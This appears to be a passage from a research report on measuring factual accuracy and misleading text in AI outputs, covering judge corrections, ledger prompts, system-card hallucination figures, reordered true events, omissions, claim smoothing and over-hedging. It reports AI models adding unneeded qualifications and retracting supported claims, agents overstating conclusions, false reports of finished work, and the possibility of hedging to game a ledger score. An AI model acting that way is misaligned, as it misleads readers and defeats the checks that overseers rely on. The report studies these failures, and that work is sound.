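Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It turns 56.1% and 61.6% back into 80% and 90%. The formula corrects the difference between two versions by dividing the reported gain by *a* − *b*, which is 0.557 here. Dividing the interval by the same number makes it 1.8 times as wide, even before allowing for uncertainty in *a* and *b*.

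The correction for a difference assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both versions. If the rates differ, the correction can increase the error. For example, using the old rates to correct the result for the new wording gives a true share of 94.4% and raises the false gain from 8 points to more than 14.

People therefore need to check a random sample of claims from each version, so that the developer can estimate *a* and *b* separately for each. With 100 truly supported claims from each version, the interval for the difference in acceptance rates is about 13 points on either side, too wide to rule out the ten-point shift in the example. Narrowing this to five points takes about 680 such claims per version. Human checks commonly cover 80 to 100 items, which is enough to detect a poor judge but not a moderate change in its behaviour. Using rates from another dataset is also risky,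 since Chen and colleagues' agent was much less accurate on climate claims than on the other two datasets.

### Separating a ledger from the text it adds

A developer who adds a ledger to a model's prompt makes the prompt longer, repeats facts that were already there and puts them in order. Any of these could change the model's answers. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separated them by comparing five versions of the same prompt:

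1. the original prompt;
2. the prompt with irrelevant text of about the same length as the ledger, which serves as a sham treatment;
3. the prompt with the relevant facts restated in plain prose;
4. the prompt with a ledger that organises the same facts by source;
5. the prompt with the ledger and a rule for weighing evidence.

Under the rule, the model should consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. It should not treat repeated reports of the same evidence as independent, or decide the matter by the order of the text alone.

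The 500 invented scenarios include conflicts such as two sources disagreeing about which cabinet holds a binder. Most scenarios have no single correct answer, so the experiment measures what influences a model's choices rather than its accuracy. It tests how far choices shift when the conflicting reports swap places in the text but the event times stay the same, and how far they shift when the prompt repeats a report without new evidence. Three Qwen models answered 20 questions per scenario under each condition. The table gives the shifts in percentage points, and for repetition the sign shows the direction.

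| Added to the prompt | Order, Qwen3.5 9B | Order, Qwen3.5 27B | Order, Qwen3.6 27B | Repetition, Qwen3.5 9B | Repetition, Qwen3.5 27B | Repetition, Qwen3.6 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16.7 | 41.8 | 26.7 | −3.0 | +1.2 | +3.2 |
| Irrelevant text | 34.9 | 16.0 | 11.7 | −6.0 | +4.0 | +7.2 |
| Facts in prose | 26.4 | 6.6 | 3.3 | +8.0 | −26.2 | −2.6 |
| Ledger | 26.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | −8.0 | −12.2 | −9.2 |
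| Ledger and rule | 26.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | −8.4 | −17.2 | −1.6 |

Without the sham, which adds irrelevant text of the same length, the comparison would greatly overstate the ledger's effect. The ledger seems to cut the effect of order on the larger Qwen3.5 model by 39.7 points, but irrelevant text alone cuts it by 25.8. Restating the facts accounts for another 9.4 points, and organising them as a ledger for only 4.5. On the smaller model, the choice of control reverses the conclusion. The ledger increases the effect of order by about 10 points compared with the original prompt, but reduces it by about 8 points compared with the sham.

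The results for repetition are less encouraging. Repeating a report hardly affected the larger Qwen3.5 model's choices until the prompt restated the facts, when it shifted them by 26.2 points. The ledger reduced that shift to 12.2 points, but adding the rule raised it to 17.2, even though the rule directly addresses repetition. Measuring only the effect of order would not have revealed these changes.

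The rule did help the two larger models use the sources' records. Zhang and colleagues swapped the records of the two sources, so that the more reliable source now supported the other answer. With the ledger alone, the swap moved the models' choices by 25.2 and 17.8 points. With the rule, it moved them by about 65 points for both. The smaller model did not use the records in any condition.

When the prompt included a trusted record that settled the question, all three models were right every time in every condition. An ordinary accuracy test on such questions would therefore have shown no difference between the five prompts.

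The experiment follows several of the practices described above. Zhang and colleagues reran the original prompt alongside the others instead of reusing old results, and calculated intervals by resampling whole scenarios. They chose 48 main comparisons in advance and applied Holm's correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter when there are many tests. With 48 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.001 instead of 0.05. The repetition results were not among the 48 comparisons, so they call for more caution.

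It is unclear how far the findings apply to stronger models. In a separate test without any aid, the order of the text moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.2 points, which leaves almost no order effect for a ledger to reduce, but repeating a report moved them by 23 points. The design applies more widely than the numbers do. For example, a developer testing search could add irrelevant passages of the same length as a sham, and one testing a revision step could ask for a rewrite without supplying any evidence.

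### What the laboratories publish

AI companies run comparisons like these before releasing a model. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and allowed the models to browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, looked for wrong claims. OpenAI published these results:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
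| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 Thinking made about 0.3 wrong claims per answer, compared with 1.1 for o3, and only half a correct claim fewer. GPT-5 Main lost 0.9 correct claims per answer and avoided about 0.4 wrong ones. Roughly 70% of the claims it lost were therefore correct, which would be a poor tradeoff for readers who can tolerate some errors.

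When people checked claims the grader had extracted, they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. These results support using the grader, but they don't show that it is equally accurate on both models, which the comparison requires.

On two public sets of questions, LongFact and the biographies from FActScore, o3 was both the grader and one of the models tested. GPT-5 Thinking still made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. If o3 tends to miss its own mistakes, the true gap is larger. However, the grader saw the whole response with each batch of claims, so differences in style could have influenced its verdicts.

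Figures from different cards are hard to compare. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 listed GPT-5 Thinking's rate of wrong claims as 1.1%, about a quarter of the original figure, but the share of its answers with a major error as 7.3%, up from 4.8%. The test or the version of the model must have changed between the two cards.

The GPT-5.6 card from July 2026 describes a good way to compare models on real use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol write the final reply again. This is fairer than comparing a new reply with an old one, because any flaw in the simulation affects both new replies. A model then labelled the replies for problems such as concealed uncertainty, which fell by 10%, and false reports of finished work, which fell by about 30%. OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories and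 used a lenient significance level of 0.1, at which one test in ten would find a change by chance.

OpenAI also discounts an apparent rise in fabricated facts, because they are very rare and the judge for that category is less precise. Rare errors are hard for any such judge to measure. If 10 replies in 10,000 contain a fabricated fact, and the judge catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the sound replies, it will flag about 109 replies in all. If a new model halves the fabrications, the judge will still flag about 104.

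The same card reports factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors on them than GPT-5.5, and repeated the flagged mistake significantly less often. OpenAI warns that such hard cases don't show how often errors occur in ordinary use. They can also favour the newer model, because they were selected for earlier models' mistakes. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and their errors are independent. On the 100 questions that the old model got wrong, the new one will make only about 10 errors, even though both are equally accurate overall. The bias is smaller in practice, because models share many mistakes and the old model doesn't repeat all of its own when tested again.

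OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant. The reduction was similar on flagged conversations, on other prompts that call for many facts, and on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, so the flagged cases alone are less likely to explain the gain. The reduction is larger than the "slightly fewer" reported in July partly because the July baseline was GPT-5.5.

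OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again uses flagged conversations. It reports substantially fewer errors for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol but gives the values only in a chart. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". This benchmark probably measures something else, perhaps misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities. The announcement also describes a test of such claims, on which Astra was three times less likely to err, and the two figures have about that ratio. A model could do well on such a test and still get many dates wrong.

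Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI later reversed its launch-day change of Astra's figure on this benchmark from 4.2% to 2%, along with a change of Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI attributed the changes to fixes and said that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that the system card gives hardly any details about the benchmark and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, OpenAI's explanation is hard to judge, because a move from 4.2% to 2% could easily be chance with 100 items but not with 5,000. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that such late changes are unsurprising, but that companies should report what has changed when they revise a score.

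Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers both factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations", according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. The model did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty, but this compares it only with other Claude models. Comparing models from different companies requires asking them all the same questions. AA-Omniscience does this for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it tests short answers from memory, so its results don't show how often a model errs in a long report written with search.

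### Little transfer to other kinds of truth-seeking

An intervention that passes a careful test of factual accuracy may not fix a model's other faults. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's AI safety fellowship programme, defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to question its own beliefs through reasoning, which honesty alone doesn't require.

The study lists seven failures of truth-seeking: hiding conceptual confusion, avoiding conclusions that might offend, repeating common wisdom, confirmation bias, sycophancy in reasoning, inconsistent beliefs, and writing too vaguely to be proved wrong. It found potentially useful measures for all but the last. For example, it measures confirmation bias by testing whether a model's starting belief predicts which way its reasoning will shift that belief, which should not be predictable if the model reasons rationally.

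Training a model on one measure failed to improve its results on another, or made them worse, about half the time. Only two pairs of measures showed significant transfer. Training for consistent answers to conceptual questions reduced confusion about them, and training for accurate forecasts made forecasts more consistent. Across system prompts, accuracy at forecasting did not correlate with accuracy at reviewing academic papers.

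One method, rewarding a model for mentioning the considerations that human writers had raised, did better and brought large improvements on other subjects and measures. But adding forecast training afterwards worked poorly, even though the two methods seemed complementary.

The study is preliminary by its own description, and some of its measures are rough. The judge's scores for the first three failures correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6. Noisy measures can hide real transfer, so the seven failures may be more closely related than these results suggest. Even so, a developer who has raised a model's factual precision would need to test separately whether the model has also become less sycophantic.

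## Texts that mislead although each claim is supported

A text can mislead even if every claim in it passes its check. Suppose a model writes this about the Ostrel Bridge:

> Marta Velling led the rebuilding of the Ostrel Bridge. Two of its piers cracked. The county closed it to traffic.

If the records support all three sentences, the text's factual precision is 100%. But most readers would conclude that Velling's work damaged the bridge. In fact, a flood cracked the piers, the county closed the bridge, and Velling then led the repairs. The ledger has no row for the false conclusion, because no sentence states it.

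*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) uses research on language and reasoning to explain such effects. Its example is "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers assume that the fight came first and helped cause the decision. If John decided before the fight, both halves of the sentence are true but the sentence misleads.

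Words like "or" and "if" can mislead in the same way. If tariffs will rise only for France, the claim that they will rise "for either France or some other European countries" is strictly true, but readers will think that other countries are at risk. People who are told that tariffs will rise if interest rates don't fall tend to assume that a fall in rates would prevent the increase. Chan and colleagues mainly criticize checkers that translate claims into formal logic, which accept all of these sentences. A judge that checks only whether the packet supports the literal claim could accept them too.

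### True events in a misleading order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark of such texts called MontageLie. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, list the events in each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A program shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new story in which each event seemed to follow from the one before. In one example, Mike's violence leads Amy to leave him and later go out with John. The reordered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

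The difficulty of each text depends on its shuffle degree, the share of pairs of events that are in the wrong order. The bridge text has three events, which form three pairs. It puts the rebuilding before both the cracks and the closure, which reverses two of the pairs, so its shuffle degree is 2/3. MontageLie's easiest texts have a shuffle degree of 80% to 90%, and its hardest 5% to 15%. Human annotators checked 200 of the texts and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

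The table shows roughly how often each checker scored a randomly chosen honest summary higher than a randomly chosen reordered one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Checker | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | Checks small claims one by one | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Checks sentences one by one | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reads the whole text with its source | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | Checks claims and the order of events | 65.3% |

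FActScore did no better than guessing, even though it used the same GPT-4o-mini model as the whole-text judge. The other results are also poor, but the models are old, and stronger ones might do much better at reading a whole text. A stronger model wouldn't help FActScore, which never compares the order of the claims.

DoveScore, which Zheng, Lapata and Pan designed, makes that comparison. It separates events from descriptions, such as a bridge's length, and checks both against the source. It then compares the order of the supported events in the text with their order in the source. The score is

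α × *S*_E × *S*_O + (1 − α) × *S*_D,

where *S*_E and *S*_D are the supported shares of the events and the descriptions, *S*_O is 1 minus the shuffle degree, and α is the share of claims that are events. The bridge text contains only events, all supported, so it scores 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 0.33. Adding three true descriptions would raise the score to 0.67 without making the story any less misleading. On the hardest texts, DoveScore (57.9%) did slightly worse than a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters that read the whole text (59.2%).

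### What a text leaves out

The bridge text also omits the flood. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) studies "half-truths", claims that are accurate but omit facts that would change what readers conclude. In its example, a politician cites the lowest unemployment rate in 50 years as proof that the government's economic policies work. Official figures confirm the rate, but the claim omits that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work and that many discouraged workers were no longer counted as unemployed. An ordinary checker labels the claim true. A careful splitter might have caught this one because the politician states the conclusion openly, but half-truths that leave readers to draw the conclusion themselves are harder to catch.

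Their method checks a claim again after an ordinary checker. It separates the evidence that the claim mentions from the evidence that it omits, and a model infers the message that the claim is meant to convey. The method then identifies what that message assumes, for example that the new jobs are secure. If the message depends on an assumption and the omitted evidence is relevant to that assumption, a model reconsiders the verdict.

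On 2,000 political claims from 2020 to 2025, the second check raised the accuracy of one strong checker from 78.3% to 81.9%. For half-true claims, F1 rose by up to 16 points. These tests drew their evidence from articles by professional fact-checkers, who had already found the missing context. A system building an ordinary ledger would have to find that context itself, and its search for evidence on the unemployment rate might miss the figures on part-time work.

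A model may struggle to explain an omission even when it has the right evidence. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, found that models given only the claim and its context could often infer how readers would interpret a message. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, especially when it did so by leaving something out.

Omission can happen without intent to mislead. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave several AI agents different facts about the same news story or moral dispute and had them discuss it for three rounds. In news discussions where every GPT-4.1 agent could read all the others' messages, the group lost 67.8% of the facts that mattered most to the issue, compared with 19.2% when the agents wrote three rounds without interacting. The remaining facts tended to be more general than the lost ones.

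GPT-5 then judged whether someone who had only the surviving facts would get a misleading picture of the issue. It judged that they would in 58% of the news stories and 65% of the moral disputes. When they had only the facts that all the agents still mentioned, the figure was 90% or more. Every row in a ledger for such a discussion could still be supported.

A true statement can also mislead when it is about the wrong case. Suppose someone asks whether a lorry may cross the Ostrel Bridge today, and the answer includes last year's weight limit, correctly dated. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six open models on questions accompanied by true statements of this kind. The models often chose the wrong answer to questions they otherwise got right, even when they separately identified the statement as inapplicable. Adding the correct context almost removed the effect.

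### Conclusions stronger than their sources

A research report may draw on dozens of documents to reach a single conclusion. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, use "smoothing" for a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. The mixed-evidence verdict covers some of these cases, but it doesn't show how far a conclusion goes beyond its sources. They measure this with a method called SmoothScore:

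1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with their original qualifications.
2. One agent searches every document the report cites for passages that support the conclusion. Another, the skeptic, searches the same documents for passages that contradict or limit it.
3. A model lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as cost or performance, and merges duplicates.
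4. The model sorts the passages by aspect, so that evidence for and against the same point sits together.
5. A judge, GPT-5, scores the conclusion by the smallest change that would make it fair.

| Score | Change needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat, leaving the conclusion much the same |
| 3 | Change an important part, such as the scope or the degree of certainty |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
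| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

For example, one report concluded that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The agents found 61 supporting passages and 77 opposing ones. In one supporting passage, a model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during such training. In an opposing one, researchers trained a strong reasoning model without reinforcement learning, using only 1,000 examples. Counting the passages would be a poor way to decide whether the conclusion holds, because one passage may refute a conclusion while another only limits it.

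Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 research questions from four datasets. The table gives the range across the datasets.

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
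| DR Tulu, an open system | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST, an open system | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Every system overstated a substantial share of its conclusions. Most overstated conclusions scored 3, meaning the central point was defensible once the missing qualification was restored.

The overstatements followed three patterns. Some reports combined separate findings into a conclusion that nobody had tested. For example, one assumed that three ways of making a model faster would work together, although the sources had examined them only separately. Others turned a result from particular conditions into a general rule. Still others used language that was too final, such as saying that one technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem it only reduces.

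Two of the paper's authors scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 matched one author exactly on 56% of the claims and came within one point on 93%. But that author gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 had scored that high, so the percentages in the table may be too high.

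GPT-5 may also exaggerate the differences between systems. The annotator's scores on the 73 claims averaged 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, while GPT-5's averaged 1.71 and 3.04. Two other judge models scored every system more harshly than the annotator did but ranked them in the same order. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

Part of the problem is that the systems didn't open most of the pages they cited. Luna opened 19% of them, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search extracts, which may leave out a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues had the two models write new reports on 61 of the questions. The models were given the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match the strength of each claim to its evidence, or both.

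| Claims scoring 3 or more | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The combination more than halved the overstated share for both models, probably because a model can't report a limitation it has never seen.

### Qualifications that add nothing

A model can also err by weakening claims that the evidence supports. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rewrite 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. For each rewrite, the model saw one paragraph and a note on where it appeared in the paper, and had to revise the paragraph to hold up under peer review. Liao and colleagues call a change defensive if it narrows or questions the original claims without support in the material the model received.

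GPT-6 Astra retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, meaning that it explicitly denied them or wrote that the results had not shown them. It softened another 38%. No other model retracted more than 1%, and the others softened between 8% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 28% (GPT-5.5). A language model classified the changes. Other models that repeated the classification also found the most retractions in Astra's text, but they disagreed more about which claims it had retracted.

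Two PhD students checked whether the caution was justified by comparing rewrites with the full papers. The rewrites came from a stronger prompt, which asked the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Of the 18 changes that both students considered retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary. Astra had mostly retracted overstated claims and explanations that the results did not establish.

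The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, 36 from Astra and 12 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 of the 60 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. Many of the redundant ones repeated a limit that the original paragraph had made clear.

Whether the models added unsupported qualifications depended heavily on the instructions. None did when Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, but a request for scientific accuracy was enough to make models add them again, even with no mention of reviewers. In another test, each model reviewed a paragraph and then revised it in response to its own review. After one round, the three GPT models had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5.

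AI reviewers preferred the cautious versions. Two models scored Astra's rewrites 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale when Astra had addressed a reviewer's concerns than when it had only polished the text. The qualifications seem to explain much of this preference. When another model deleted only the qualifications from rewrites by four models, the average score fell by 0.8 points. The score fell further when the model deleted more words, so lost content may explain some of the drop.

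Four human readers had the opposite reaction to Astra's rewrites. They rated the cautious versions harder to read, with effort rising from 2.55 to 3.60 on a seven-point scale, and thought the authors sounded less certain. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the extra effort did not measurably harm their understanding. Four readers are too few to generalize from.

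### When the ledger becomes the target

Neither Singha Roy and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues trained a model to score well on a ledger, so we can only infer how such training would affect the strength of a model's wording. It could plausibly make the wording too strong or too weak.

A caveat is often another claim to check, and evidence for it can be hard to find. Suppose an answer about the Ostrel Bridge ends with "Nobody has tested the new deck with the heaviest lorries." Sources rarely record what nobody has done, so its row in the ledger would probably be marked "missing evidence". Deleting the sentence would raise the answer's precision but make the rest sound more certain than it should.

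Hedging can also raise the score. Sources disagree about whether the county rebuilt the bridge because of flood damage, so changing that claim to "flood damage may have contributed to the rebuilding" improves it and would let it pass. But "the bridge may have opened in 1931" would also pass, even though the register gives the exact day and the hedge doesn't help the reader. If a model learned to hedge every claim, its ledger score would be excellent but its texts would be much less informative.

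Existing experiments give some support to the second worry. Liao and colleagues showed that asking a model to check claims can lead it to add needless qualifications, and that AI reviewers reward them. A ledger that returns doubtful claims to a model for revision works much like their cycle of review and revision, so it might have the same effect. Liao and colleagues advise against using AI review scores to choose or train revisions unless someone also checks the qualifications against the evidence.

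SmoothScore would have a similar weakness as a training reward, because it penalises only overstatement. In one report, a system wrote that protection for a model's important parameters "should be soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". This claim scored 4 because some sources supported freezing. The corresponding claim in the improved report listed freezing and soft protection as two of several options, and scored 1. It matches the sources better but no longer includes a recommendation.

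### Checking beyond the rows

Coverage checklists, which some developers use as training rewards, are one way to penalise omissions. *Beyond Precision* (2026) gives more weight to the facts that matter most to the question. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) also checks order and overall patterns. Its benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions that people might ask about something they see through smart glasses, such as what a dish is and how to make it.

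For each question, a model and expert annotators describe a good answer in terms of required facts, lists from which any few items will do, steps that must be in order, and general points that no single fact conveys. Fixed rules turn this description into about 15 yes-or-no checks, because judges are more consistent on such checks than when they grade a whole answer at once. Within each level of importance, the score is

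(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*),

where *M* is the number of checks the answer meets, *P* the number it partly meets, *S* the number it misses and *C* the number it contradicts.

Suppose a checklist for the bridge covers the cracks, the closure, the rebuilding, the flood as the cause of the cracks, and the order of events. The misleading text meets three checks, omits the flood and contradicts the order. It therefore scores (3 − 2) / (3 + 1 + 2), or 0.17, although its factual precision is 100%. Putting the events in the right order would raise the score to 4/5, or 0.80.

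Omission was the main weakness of all 14 models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 58.7%, but missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest, 2.6%, but missed 38.6%.

Checklists take a lot of work to write. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues needed several rounds of research and human revision, and found that general annotators could not improve on the model's drafts. A checklist also misses errors that its writers didn't anticipate. If no item covered the order of events, the bridge text would lose points only for leaving out the flood.

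In whole-text judging, a judge reads the complete answer with its sources, without anyone having to anticipate the error. This did better than claim-by-claim checking on MontageLie, but the AI reviewers in Liao and colleagues' study also read whole paragraphs, and they rewarded redundant caution. A single overall score also gives an author little indication of what to correct. *ElementCheck* compromises by checking whole sentences instead of fragments, but acknowledges that this only partly addresses causal links and evidence spread over several paragraphs.

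A ledger could instead give implied claims their own rows. Chan and colleagues propose that a model list the conclusions readers are likely to draw from a claim and that a checker test each one. The original claim would be scored by the share that pass. For the bridge text, the list should include "Velling's rebuilding caused the cracks", which the newspaper report on the flood contradicts. The model might invent conclusions that no reader would draw, so people would need to check a sample of the lists.

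*Design Sketches* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a similar test called "pedantic mode". The test would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to a model and check each one against sources. The model would lose points for any statement that readers could take as false, including ambiguously misleading ones. This is a design idea without test results.

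Pedantic mode addresses implication directly, but its result depends on which reader the evaluator imagines. A very careful reader would not infer from the bridge text that Velling caused the cracks, but an ordinary reader might. The evaluator therefore needs to include the conclusions ordinary readers draw, and could check what these are by asking some of them what they took from the text.

The test could also encourage defensive writing, since the easiest way to rule out every false reading is to add a qualification for each one. Forethought proposes a separate measure of clarity that penalises "hedging that hides commitments", and suggests varying the tests so that models don't learn to satisfy one formula. A ledger could also guard against this by giving each qualification its own row and requiring evidence that the limitation is real. For example, the doubt in "may have opened in 1931"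 would fail because the register gives the date.

When an implied claim fails, the author has to correct the impression without adding a string of caveats. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading news previews, found that corrections often depended on restoring missing context rather than on extensive rewriting. When a preview misled about cause or timing, the correction often had to state the relation explicitly. This sentence about the bridge restores the context and states the order of events: "After a flood cracked two piers and the county closed the Ostrel Bridge, Marta Velling led its rebuilding."
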